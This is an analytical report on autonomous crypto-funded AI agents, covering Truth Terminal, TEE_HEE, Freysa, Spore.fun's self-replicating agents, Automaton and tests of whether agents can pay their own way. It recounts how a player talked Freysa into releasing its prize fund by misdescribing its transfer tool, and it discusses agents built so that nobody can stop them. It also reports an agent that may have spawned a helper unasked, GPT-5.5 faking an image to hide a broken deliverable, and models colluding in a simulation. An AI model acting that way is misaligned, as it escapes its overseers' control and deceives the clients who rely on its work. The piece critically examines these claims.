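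These figures are market capitalisations, the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. If there are a billion tokens and one of them sells for 30 cents, the market capitalisation is $300 million, even if buyers have spent only a small fraction of that. Andreessen therefore overstated the result when he said the bot had created $300 million in value. Most holders could not have sold at that price, because large sales would have pushed it down.

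Truth Terminal's own holdings were much smaller. According to Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, it became a millionaire on 20 October. Its tokens were mostly gifts from fans and scammers, who made thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour and sent some to its wallet, hoping the association would raise their price.

### Who held the wallet

In a post that ChainCatcher reported, Ayrey wrote that he managed Truth Terminal's wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity, such as a trust, designed to meet the bot's needs. He would leave its token holdings alone until there was a transparent process for making decisions. He also disclosed that he personally held 1.25 million GOAT, which other people had given him. He said he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers but had not traded since the excitement began, because he knew too much about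 how the bot worked for that to be fair.

The arrangement made Ayrey a target, and attacking him did not require tricking the model. Dodge reports that someone in Australia hacked him, cheated token buyers and lost the proceeds in online casinos.

In January 2025 Ayrey set up the foundation he had promised. According to ChainCatcher, it lets the bot enter into contracts with the help of human custodians, and it manages the wallets and intellectual property. The foundation also sold the bot's Fartcoin privately instead of on public exchanges. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey made the sale conditional on the buyer holding the tokens responsibly.

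By March 2025 Truth Terminal was talking with invited guests on a forum run by Ayrey's research lab, Upward Spiral. The guests included people who knew about AI consciousness research and child development. Ayrey said Truth Terminal had become sweeter and had repeatedly offered to give him all its memecoin money. He hoped it would one day choose to invest in the lab and join his board.

So Truth Terminal was never self-sovereign. It had money, but people controlled the wallet at every stage, and it could not have paid a hosting bill against their wishes. It was not abandoned either, since Ayrey was, if anything, unusually attentive.

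### What sealing out the operator can prove

Nous Research and its partners launched TEE_HEE, the agent they nicknamed a "pet rock", the same month GOAT appeared. They offered it as an answer to the doubts about Truth Terminal. They called those doubts the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside.

Because the password was locked inside the TEE, no operator could write or delete TEE_HEE's posts. The loop posted without waiting for approval, so no one could choose among drafts as Ayrey did. Nous Research claimed that any agent that cannot prove it exclusively owns its accounts is "just a sophisticated puppet".

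The proof shows only that a particular published program is running and that nobody has interfered with it since launch. A program that posted the same advertisement every half hour would pass the same check, even though its author had decided everything in advance. Finding out how much the model decides requires reading the code and the prompts. The makers published their code, so outsiders can do this to a degree they couldn't with Truth Terminal.

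This protection lasted only for the planned seven days. The launch post does not record what became of the account after that.

### Talking an agent out of its money

Sealed hardware prevents an agent's operator from accessing its key, but it doesn't stop a stranger from persuading the model to use the key on the stranger's behalf.

Freysa was a game in which people tried to talk an AI agent into giving away money. In November 2024, its anonymous developers gave the agent a prize fund and told it never to pay the money out. Anyone could pay to send it a message arguing otherwise, and most of each fee went into the fund. The 482nd message won the whole fund, about $47,000 in ether. Its sender told the agent that the function for approving transfers was for incoming money, then offered to donate $100. The agent called that function to accept the donation, which released the money.

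The winner got Freysa to give the money away by misrepresenting what its own tool did, and did not need to change the model's goal of protecting the money. The damage was limited because the developers had staked only the prize fund and expected somebody to win it eventually.

Lobstar Wilde, an agent with an X account and a crypto wallet, had no rules to contain a mistake. In 2026 it reportedly sent about $441,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for $310. The transfer was roughly 1,400 times the request, which looks more like an error about quantity than deliberate generosity. The actual loss may have been smaller, because the $441,000 figure depends on the tokens' market price, and selling so many at once would have lowered that price.

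A wallet that blocked any payment above $500 would have allowed the gift and stopped the mistake. Banks routinely impose limits like this. But somebody has to set the limit and be able to raise it when circumstances change, and that person has some control over the agent. Builders who want an agent that nobody can override have to give up the limit or set it permanently before launch.

### Agents that ask and get nothing

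Truth Terminal's request for money reached a wealthy investor who found it funny. Most agents that ask for money don't reach such an investor. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, September 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that the news site Futurism received over six weeks from senders who said they were AI agents in need of money. The senders had human names and said they came from iLands, a company that describes itself as a "user-generated agent network".

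Many offered to write articles, while others offered fact-checking or the chance to name any street on Earth. One agent, Yun, had a profile picture that appeared to show a child. It wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform and that its service listing had attracted no orders in 26 days. It said that it ran on a budget of tokens (units of computing use, not cryptocurrency) and that every action reduced the budget, "which makes looking for work a survival mechanic for me".

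The emails are good evidence that software is sending such appeals, but weaker evidence that Yun would stop running, because that claim comes from a message designed to get money from the reader. If the budget works as described, someone designed it that way and could top it up, and the company could change the rule that makes Yun's "survival" depend on it.

Yun wrote that it had not pitched to one publication because of its policy against AI-written submissions. Tangermann objected less to the offers than to the attempt to make readers feel sorry for a program. He also pointed out that the offers made no commercial sense, since a publisher that wanted AI-written articles could generate them for free.

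### Why builders want agents that nobody can override

Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed experts, founders and developers about this question. The interviewees were involved with agents that combine language models with blockchains and TEEs. In crypto jargon, a "trustless" system is one that people can use without having to trust whoever runs it.

Such agents appeal to people who distrust AI companies. A company that runs an ordinary agent can quietly change its instructions, censor it or take its money. If nobody can override the agent, its users do not have to trust anyone's promise not to interfere. The study weighs this benefit against the unreliability of language models, which still make things up. Safeguards against a dishonest operator also prevent an honest one from correcting mistakes like Lobstar Wilde's payment.

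Interviews like these are a good way to learn what reasons builders give, but not how common each reason is. People who have already committed to a technology are also likely to describe its purpose favourably.

The makers of the agents above also had other reasons, including showmanship. Nous Research compared an agent with a human minder to a tightrope walker wearing safety ropes and wrote that audiences want the real thing. The same post includes a declaration that AIs are "genuine subjects" with a right to refuse requests that conflict with their interests. Someone who believes this will see an override as an intrusion on the agent, whereas the interviewees argue for protecting its users.

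Andreessen imagined commercial AI systems that raise money for films, pay for training data, or find a good site for solar panels and invite the public to invest. None of this work requires an agent that nobody can stop. A program with a company account and a spending limit could do it if the payment system accepted the program.

Ayrey's reasons were partly about AI safety. He thinks large laboratories focus too much on control and that a diverse population of benevolent AIs would limit the damage any one bad actor could do. He told Agnew he wanted to fill future training data with hopeful text so that later models would absorb it. In his view, treating Truth Terminal with dignity adds a good story about humans and AI to that data.

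Truth Terminal's history gives a reason to doubt this plan. Ayrey tried to copy his curiosity and self-reflection, but he sampled his conversations badly and got an AI that behaved like a nihilistic teenager. If one careful hobbyist can miss his target by that much, a large population of home-made AIs might well be diverse without being benevolent. His supporters could reply that the point of having many AIs is that one odd one does little harm. That reply is more convincing for an agent that writes jokes than for one that can copy itself or move other people's money.

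### Who gains when an agent seems to act alone

Lazar placed Truth Terminal between performance art, unorthodox alignment research and a pump-and-dump, a scheme in which promoters talk up an asset and then sell it to the people they have convinced. A memecoin's price depends on attention, and a story about an AI becoming a millionaire attracts more of it than one about a man in New Zealand receiving tokens. Anyone who held GOAT therefore stood to gain if the public believed the bot was acting by itself.

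That included Ayrey, although his disclosure and his statement that he had stopped trading count in his favour. Andreessen said that he held no GOAT and had no financial interest in it, but he and his co-host used the story to argue for looser US regulation of crypto, an industry in which their firm invests. Nous Research stated that TEE_HEE had no connection with any token, but a convincing demonstration also advertised its makers' technology. iLands' product is an agent that appears to be fighting for survival.

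When people have an interest in a claim, the parts outsiders can check deserve more weight, though the claim may still be true. Blockchains record that the wallets exist and what passed through them, and anyone on X could read the posts, so the agents and the money were real. But neither the blockchain nor the posts show whether a model or a person decided to make a payment, or how many drafts somebody discarded before a post appeared. An attestation like TEE_HEE's can rule out interference after launch. For Truth Terminal, Ayrey could answer much of the question by publishing the drafts he rejected with those he let through.

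## Field experiments with agents that create other agents

When an agent sets up other agents, it is harder to work out who is behind any of them, because each new agent is a step further from the person who launched the first one. A self-spawning agent gives the agents it creates money or accounts, either because its makers designed it to or on its own initiative. The best-documented example is Spore.fun, which the crypto project Phala opened to the public on 25 December 2024. Phala rents out TEEs, the sealed processors that TEE_HEE's makers used to lock themselves out. In *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?*, Phala's founder, Marvin Tong (2024), promised agents that would reproduce "completely free from human intervention".

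*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed the agents over the next few months. Hu and Rong work in artificial life, a field in which researchers try to reproduce features of living things in software. Earlier simulations such as Tierra and Avida let small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a closed computer world. The programs evolved new strategies for a while, including parasitism, and then stopped producing anything new. Some researchers suspect that this happens because a closed world runs out of new problems. Spore.fun placed its agents in a real market, where strangers could in principle keep supplying new problems. Hu and Rong concede that the run lasted only five generations and did not demonstrate open-ended evolution.

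### The life cycle of a Spore.fun agent

Each agent runs on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents with wallets and social media accounts. The agent starts with a file of settings, which the makers call its genome, such as how often it posts and how its prompts are worded. It issues a memecoin on Pump.fun, a site where anyone can create a token on the Solana blockchain, then sets up an X account and starts looking for an audience. It is designed to pay Phala for the sealed machine with the proceeds from the token.

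If the token's valuation reaches $500,000, the agent creates offspring. Each child gets a wallet, a token and a randomly altered copy of the parent's settings. An agent that does not reach that valuation within a set time (Hu and Rong give 14 days as an example) shuts itself down, and any remaining money goes to a common treasury.

The $500,000 target is a market capitalisation, so reaching it does not give an agent that much to spend. In May 2025 the original agent's token had a market value of $1.1 million, while its wallet held about a tenth of that.

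### What the researchers counted

Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts that the original agent made on X between January and April 2025. Of these, 946 were original posts and 16,268 were replies to other accounts. They also traced token launches, prices and payments on the Solana blockchain, and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each.

They report two offspring in the second generation, named Adam and Eve, then six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 all thirteen were gone and only the original agent remained, with $114,072 in its wallet.

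The evidence is less independent than the list of methods suggests. Hu and Rong took the offspring counts from a fan wiki, and they thank the developers for supplying data about the agents. The counts give Adam and Eve six children in total, but *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes a rule of two children per successful parent. That rule would allow them only four, unless one of them reproduced more than once or the developers changed the rule.

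The study also doesn't compare any agent's income with its hosting bill, although Hu and Rong write that they observed every stage of the life cycle, including payment for computing. A reader can't tell whether any of the fourteen agents covered its costs from its token, or for how long. Phala, which hosted the agents, had also built Spore.fun and had good reason to keep it running.

Hu and Rong are also inclined to believe stories about independent machines. Their background section repeats the story that Truth Terminal issued the GOAT token itself. This is a reason to trust what they report against the agents' independence more than what they report for it.

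### Snipers and trolls

The developers had not expected snipers, the traders and bots that try to buy new tokens before anyone else can. The price of a token on Pump.fun starts low and rises as people buy it. Wallets on Solana are public, so snipers could see a parent agent preparing to launch a child and buy the cheapest tokens as soon as they existed. That left little for ordinary buyers and drained the money meant to support trading in the child's token.

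Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1", which presumably means the first attempts at offspring, since the original agent survived. The developers hurriedly wrote a patch that spread each launch over seven candidate tokens and kept the one the snipers had affected least. Legitimate buyers lost out and complained of a "pre-announced rug" (a rug is a token whose promoters abandon it once people have paid). A later version launched tokens in random stages and dropped any whose early purchases looked suspicious.

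The study compares this to predators and prey evolving in response to each other. The analogy gives the agents too much credit, because their adaptations came from programmers rather than from mutation and selection. The launch rules also changed from one generation to the next, which makes the generations harder to compare.

Even friendly speculators caused problems. They put large sums into the ADAM and EVE tokens almost as soon as the tokens existed, before either agent had done much. The designers meant the $500,000 target to identify agents with good settings, but such an early price rise couldn't reflect how well the agents acted, and probably reflected people's excitement about Spore.fun that week.

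Strangers could also change how the agents talked. According to the developers, an agent stored every reply and mention it received and drew on them when writing later posts. If trolls repeated an insult often enough, the agent would start repeating it too. The sealed processor did not prevent this, because the agent itself was storing the insults.

### Adam and Eve

Two agents with identical code, Adam and Eve, reacted differently when a developer proposed adding "community DNA", or traits suggested by people, to the next generation. Adam posted that he wanted "no human-interaction features" in his descendants, while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then wrote up the difference as a policy he called "Adam-left / Eve-right". Adam's line would launch tokens with no protection against snipers, accepting many deaths in the hope of a few very large successes. Eve's line would take suggestions from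 people, limit how much each person could put in, and set aside fixed shares of its money for trading, running costs and a payment to the parent.

Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' different experiences on X. Because all Spore.fun agents use the same language model, Hu and Rong reason that only memory could have made the two diverge. They call the result a kind of cultural speciation.

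A simpler explanation is chance. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so one model can give opposite answers to the same question even with the same memory. Hu and Rong had only one answer each from Adam and Eve, so they could not separate the effect of experience from chance. That would require putting the proposal many times to copies with Adam's memory and copies with Eve's, and checking whether the answers differed consistently.

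The dates also fit poorly with their claim that "two weeks of divergent social experience" turned the clones into founders of different systems. The ID of a post on X encodes when it was posted, and the ID in their link to Tong's memo corresponds to 31 December 2024, six days after Spore.fun opened. Their collection of posts does not resolve the discrepancy, because it starts in January and comes from the parent agent.

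It is also unclear whether the agents made policy in any strong sense, since each expressed a preference and a person turned the two preferences into launch rules and budgets. If Adam and Eve had identical code, the random changes meant to distinguish siblings either did not happen or did not reach them. The episode does show that two copies of an agent can publicly commit to different things within days, so anyone who had tested only Eve would have been wrong about what Adam would commit to.

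### Who could step in

Hu and Rong consider the developers' patches crucial to the survival of the later generations of Spore.fun's agents. This is enough to refute Phala's advertising, which still describes the agents as evolving "without human intervention".

According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas*, holders of a parent agent's token voted on the characteristics and purpose of its children. Phala's *FHE-Powered AI-FI with Mind Network* warns that attackers could buy influence in these votes and distort both the outcome and the market, and it proposes encrypting the votes. Voters cannot intervene once an agent is running, so Hu and Rong classify voting as indirect influence, but choosing an agent's purpose before it exists is a large part of what an operator does.

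The developers could also terminate any agent at will with a "kill switch", according to Hu and Rong. A TEE does not prevent this, because it guarantees only that nobody can interfere with the program in ways the program doesn't allow. If the program includes an off switch, the sealed hardware protects that switch too.

Later papers leave out the developers' ability to terminate the agents. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites the Spore study to support the claim that agents already operate with "no human able to reach in and stop them". Hu and Rong's own *Sovereign Agents*, published the year after the study, places Spore.fun near the top of its scale because, it says, the developers cannot terminate the agents. The developers may have given up that ability in the meantime. If they did not, the 2025 study deserves more weight, because it draws on interviews with the people who could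 terminate the agents, and Spore.fun belongs much lower on the scale.

X could also block the agents. It limits every account to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its developer tools, and in April 2025 introduced a policy against inauthentic accounts that lets it suspend bots. The daily limit probably mattered little, because the original agent averaged roughly 140 posts a day over the four months. The phone requirement matters more, because a program in a TEE can generate its own password but still needs somebody to hold a phone contract. Hu and Rong conclude that the agents' sovereignty was provisional.

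### Whether the original agent still runs

The token peaked at about eight cents on 1 January 2025, according to CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price*, which valued the billion tokens in existence at roughly $81 million. By late November 2026 their value had fallen 99.92% to $61,630, and the day's trading totaled less than seven cents. The original agent would now fall far short of qualifying to reproduce.

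Solana Compass' *SPORE (SPORE) Coin Price* describes the agent Spore as "silent on X since January 2026". The Grid, a directory of crypto projects, still listed Spore as active in July, but that listing may be out of date.

The program may still be running despite its silence on X. X may have suspended the account or restricted its access, in which case the agent could be writing posts that never appear. The agent may also have run out of money. Hu and Rong don't break down the $114,072 in the wallet. If all of it was in the agent's own token, it would now be worth about $6,000, whereas bitcoin or dollar-linked tokens might have paid the rent for years. Phala could settle the question by checking whether the machine is on, and an outsider could look for recent payments from the wallet. Until someone checks, one can say only that the agent has probably stopped, or at least no longer does anything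 people notice.

### The OpenClaw agent and its "child"

Spore.fun's agents reproduced because their makers had written a rule for it. A story from February 2026 seemed to involve less planning. The agent in it ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for always-on AI assistants. According to *Cause for Concern* (2026), an article on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC, the agent rented a server, put a second bot on it, and bought that bot access to an outside service it needed. The article says that "No human even knew it was happening" and that the agent paid in bitcoin from its own wallet over the Lightning Network, which handles small, fast payments.

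The story comes from Alby, which makes an open-source bitcoin wallet and used less dramatic wording itself. Alby (2026) called the event an "experiment" in a social media post, and a man named Roland discussed it for the company in an interview with Roxom TV. If Roland or a colleague told the agent to set up a second one, as the word "experiment" suggests, it carried out an instruction unusually thoroughly. If nobody did, it acted like the hypothetical bookkeeping agent that created a helper without permission.

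Alby also called this the first AI agent to spawn a child and pay for its own infrastructure with bitcoin over Lightning. That may be true with all of those qualifications, but MEXC left them out and announced something "no machine has done before", although Adam and Eve had appeared more than a year earlier.

Alby has a commercial interest in the story. Its page *Bitcoin payments in OpenClaw the fast and secure way* promotes its tools for this kind of payment and says that a wallet turns an agent into a "sovereign participant in the global economy". The page also promises payment "without human intervention for every cent spent", which is a more modest and more believable claim because it allows for a person who fills the wallet and sets its limits.

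The purchases are plausible. Software can pay a Lightning invoice, and the two companies Alby names as sellers, LNVPS and PayPerQ, would have records of the sales. But the published account comes from Alby, and it concerns spending. If somebody else filled the wallet, an agent and the agent it creates can pay their bills only until the money runs out.

### Automaton and the difference between registering and earning

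Conway Research built Automaton around that limit. Its creator, Sigil Wen, describes it as a "self-improving, self-replicating, sovereign AI agent with write access to the real world". He also warns that some things may break and invites strangers to help fix them. An automaton that makes enough money can set up other agents with their own wallets and starting funds, which must also earn enough to cover their own costs.

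In an interview on 19 February 2026, Wen claimed that thousands of agents were already running on their own and competing for revenue from prediction markets and software subscriptions, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). An article on MEXC reports that over 18,000 agents were registered within days of the launch. It also mentions a token and nearly six million views for Wen's posts.

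Nobody appears to have audited either figure, and neither measures whether automatons support themselves, because anyone curious can register an agent and let it run on the starting money. To show that they do, Conway would have to publish how many were still running months later on payments from people outside the project, excluding top-ups from owners and payments between agents.

However, Wen also said in the interview that agents were using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. He offered this as a sign of activity, but an agent that spends $1,000 in ten minutes has to earn $6,000 an hour to keep running.

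The copies may also depend on Conway more than the word "sovereign" implies. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* describes Automaton as having an open-source "body" and a closed-source "vital system". Anyone can copy the published code, but if the parts that keep an agent running are private, whoever operates those parts can shut off every copy that relies on them. Conway declares its automatons independent while renting out the servers they run on, much as Phala did with Spore.fun's agents.

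COAI Research's *Position* uses Automaton to discuss gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence as AI systems take over economic work, without any single moment of takeover. Thousands of solvent automatons would be some evidence for such a trend, whereas thousands that run on credit are evidence that people enjoy launching them.

### Platforms where an agent stops when its money runs out

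Build or Die turns the same idea into an ordinary hosting product. According to Build or Die's *Autonomous AI Agents*, a customer writes a goal, picks a language model and pays a deposit. The agent gets its own virtual machine, wallet, browser and email address, and the platform deducts its running costs from the deposit. As the money runs down, the agent's status changes from "thriving" to "warning", "critical" and finally "dying". When the money runs out, the owner has 24 hours to add more before the platform makes the shutdown permanent.

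The company claims that no other platform enforces "survival-by-budget" in this way, though Spore.fun had a version of the rule in 2024 and Automaton has one too. The company also estimates that a lightly active agent on its cheapest plan costs $3 to $15 a month. One agent on its public list sells memes for a cent each, although people already make memes for free. It would have to sell 300 to 1,500 memes a month to cover the estimated cost.

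An agent's survival on such a platform is therefore weak evidence that it earns money, because its owner can keep it running for the price of a coffee even if it earns nothing. Build or Die directs visitors to a separate leaderboard to see which agents "are actually earning". The leaderboard would be more informative if it separated sales to outside customers from sales to other agents on the platform, whose money may come from their owners' deposits.

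The rule's one real safety benefit is that a forgotten agent stops within weeks, without anyone having to find it, unless it earns more than it costs to run.

### What a live release can show

Researchers could have tested much of this in a laboratory, without involving the public. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) ran self-copying server software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a market for rented servers. With simulated income, the population stayed between 40 and 80 servers for 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. They could observe the population for that long, vary the income and see what changed. Hu and Rong could do none of this, because Spore.fun ran once, in a collapsing market, under rules its developers kept rewriting.

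But a replica contains only the dangers its builders thought of. Spore.fun's developers did not foresee the snipers, so they would not have simulated them. They would probably have left out the trolls too, and they could not have included a policy that X had not yet written. Anyone can simulate these dangers now that Hu and Rong have described them, but someone had to encounter them in public first.

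Masumori and colleagues first tested their self-copying picture contracts on a practice network where the currency was worthless, and planned to move to the real Ethereum network afterwards. Outsiders can take part in such a trial without losing anything, but snipers would also have had no motive to attack it. Spore.fun's most informative results came from using real money, which also exposed people to harm.

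### The people who did not consent

In his launch essay, Tong did warn buyers not to invest lightly and described Spore.fun as "not a system to entrust your savings to". Memecoin traders generally know that they are gambling, and many would be insulted to be told they needed a consent form.

Hu and Rong doubt that this is enough. They ask whether anyone had adequately explained the added risk of a market whose issuer is an unpredictable program, and who should answer for losses caused by an agent's children and grandchildren. Anyone who bought near the peak and held on lost money. In late November 2026 Solana Compass counted 18,669 holders of a token worth about $60,000 in total, or roughly $3.20 each on average.

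The warning did not help people who never bought a token. The original agent sent more than 16,000 replies to other accounts in four months. It stored people's responses in its memory, and they shaped its later posts. Some of these people must have known about Spore.fun, but others were presumably just arguing with an account on X. A university researcher would normally need an ethics committee's approval to run such an experiment. Hu and Rong were studying agents that a company had already released, so they could decide only whether to observe them.

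*Ode to Tunnel Vision*, a sarcastic and alarmed forum post about these projects, argues that researchers should be paid until retirement to study self-copying agents in closed environments. It warns that markets could favour whichever agents are most ruthless at gathering resources. Spore.fun offers little support for that warning, since all thirteen offspring died within five months and hype seems to have mattered more than skill. But an experiment on strangers who haven't consented needs justifying even if the agents turn out to be feeble, because nobody knows that beforehand.

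According to TBPN Digest, Wen replied that developing autonomous AI in the open is safer than developing it in private. Openness did help with Spore.fun, where public wallets and posts let outsiders check some of Phala's claims. But a developer can publish code and records without releasing agents among the public. The builders most eager to release agents may not consider which approach is safer at all. The forum post quotes Moloch Research, whose agent NAVIR is supposed to become impossible to stop, as uninterested in defining harm because "we are building what is possible".

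Developers who go ahead anyway could at least reduce the harm to others. Tong's memo limited how much each person could put into the tokens of Eve's descendants. Applying the same limit to every token would have capped each person's losses while keeping real traders in the market. People on X could have made an informed choice about whether to answer if each account had carried a plain notice that it belonged to an experiment and that the agent stored replies.

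## Controlled tests of whether an agent can pay its own way

Live releases such as Spore.fun did not settle whether an agent can earn enough to cover its costs. Researchers can test this more directly by giving an agent paid work or a business to run and comparing its income with its spending.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues express the requirement as an inequality. An agent funds itself over some period, such as a week, if

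expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transactions + failed attempts

Inference is the cost of running the language model. Tools are the outside services the agent pays for, hosting is its rented computer and storage, and transactions are the fees on cryptocurrency payments. The last term covers money spent on work that fails or has to be redone. It can be the largest cost, though it is easy to overlook. If each attempt costs $10 and one in five succeeds, each success costs $50 on average.

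Qu and colleagues also cite the model developer MiniMax, which reports running costs of about a dollar an hour under certain configurations, and a developer's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. At MiniMax's rate, running an agent constantly for a week (168 hours) would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the $200.

Both figures are weak evidence. MiniMax has an interest in quoting a low cost, and because it sells models, its one-dollar figure may cover only inference. The remaining $32 would then have to cover the other four costs. The $200 figure comes from an anecdote about one week and works out to at most ten cents a post.

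Even if both figures were right, the margin would be thin. The condition concerns average revenue, so an agent that meets it can still run out of money during a bad stretch. One week without income would cost this agent $168, and it would need more than five ordinary weeks to earn that back.

### How long a windfall lasts

An agent with savings can fail the break-even test for years and keep running. The original Spore.fun agent had $114,072 in its wallet in May 2025. If it spent $168 a week, that would last about 13 years with no income.

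Even income that doesn't cover an agent's costs makes its savings last longer, because the savings only have to cover the weekly shortfall. The $50,000 that Andreessen sent to Truth Terminal would pay for a $168-a-week agent for a little under six years. If the agent also earned $100 a week, the shortfall would be $68 and the money would last 14 years. An abandoned agent therefore doesn't need a working business to keep going, since one generous donor or one popular memecoin may be enough.

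But no company has sold access to a large language model for thirteen years, so the agent's supplier might well retire the model before the money runs out. The money might also lose value. If the wallet held only the agent's own token, the fall in the token's price would have left enough for roughly eight months.

The hourly cost makes an even bigger difference. An automaton that spent $6,000 an hour would use up $114,072 in 19 hours. At Build or Die's upper estimate of $15 a month for a lightly active agent, the same sum would last more than 600 years. Agents that do very little, such as posting a few times a day, are probably the most likely to outlast their operators on a windfall.

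### Freelance work

A test with many jobs gives better evidence about earnings than a story about one blog. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while a few expensive ones raised the mean to $632.60.

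The agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Human evaluators compare the agent's version with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. Qu and colleagues rely on that figure, but it is now out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a slightly higher score, 16.1%, because evaluators had assessed only 218 of the projects before the US government restricted access to the model. An agent that depended on Fable 5 could have lost access too, however much money the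 agent had.

Part of the improvement comes from more generous conditions. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original tests allowed an agent to spend up to $30 on each project. The newer ones allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours, professional software and a second agent to criticise the work. These conditions are reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but a self-funding agent would have to pay for them.

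The published results don't include each model's profit, but it can be roughly estimated by assuming that an agent takes on every project, receives the mean price when its work is acceptable and gets nothing otherwise.

| Agent | Automation rate | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
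| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

An agent that spent up to the limit every time would roughly break even with Opus 4.8 and lose money with the other models. Actual spending must have been lower, because the Center for AI Safety chose limits that most projects would not reach. On these assumptions, Fable 5 would make a profit if it spent less than $100 per project on average.

Fable 5's income could also be much lower. Scale Labs found that earlier agents succeeded mostly in areas such as sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval. If the projects Fable 5 gets right are typically worth $200 rather than $632.60, it would earn about $32 per attempt. Publishing the price of each accepted project and what the agent spent on it would show whether the agent covers its costs.

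An agent could improve its odds by taking only jobs it is good at, but it would need to know which ones those are. Choosing short jobs would not help, because the Center for AI Safety found that models were no more successful on projects that took people less time. Models also overrate finished work. In the Center's tests, an AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was malformed in a way that anyone who opened it would have noticed.

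Mazeika and colleagues define autoflation as the fall in the total cost of the projects if clients use AI wherever it succeeds and people everywhere else. The formula assigns an infinite cost to a failed AI attempt, so the client never chooses it and the money spent on it is left out of the total. That makes sense for estimating what clients might save, but a self-funding agent has to pay for its failures. Qu and colleagues were right to complain that researchers lack good tests that measure revenue and costs together.

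### Simulated vending machines

In a business, unlike a freelance job, one mistake can cause others for months. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs, tests how models handle this by having them run a simulated vending machine.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, looked for a support team that did not exist and sent notices that the business was closing. When the simulation continued to charge fees, the model sent an email headed "EMERGENCY: Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination". An abandoned agent that behaved this way could keep paying fees for a business it had stopped running.

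Newer models do much better at a harder version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and scores each model by its average final balance over five runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers a test in which three models ran competing machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average balance of $11,182. That is about $215 per simulated week, close to what the blogging agent reportedly earned. However, $168 a week in running costs can't be subtracted from this figure, because a simulated week doesn't take a week to run.

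A language model may also be an expensive way to do this kind of work. *AutoVend* (2026) tests agents on a network of vending machines where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five models did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for stock control. Such a program also has no inference bill. In a business this predictable, simple self-supporting software of the kind Maxwell imagined in 2011 might survive longer than an agent built on a language model.

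### Real shops and real customers

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the idea with a real vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the first phase lost money because the agent made mistakes and gave discounts that people could exploit. The second phase went better, but the companies had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles at once, so nobody can tell which of these helped.

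One of the extra roles was a second agent acting as chief executive. A trial at a newspaper's offices used the same arrangement. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and was ruined after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, which the second agent's supervision evidently did not prevent.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the vending machine led to AI-run shops and cafés within about a year. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Under the break-even condition, the egg order counts as a failed attempt.

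The fullest accounts come from Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after about five months the shop had taken in around $20,000 and had just over $60,000 of its budget left. Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for using its models.

That AI bill is roughly $5.50 an hour, more than five times MiniMax's figure. At Luna's rate, the Spore.fun wallet would last a little over two years instead of 13. The bill was as large as the shop's total sales, before rent, wages or stock. The lease costs $7,500 a month, so the shop would have needed nearly three times its sales to cover just the rent and the model.

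Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* puts the shop "down $62,000" after four months, which seems to conflict with etailment's figures, though both show a loss. The larger loss may include the AI bill, since the missing $40,000 and the $20,000 for Anthropic total about that much. Or someone may have confused the money left with the money lost.

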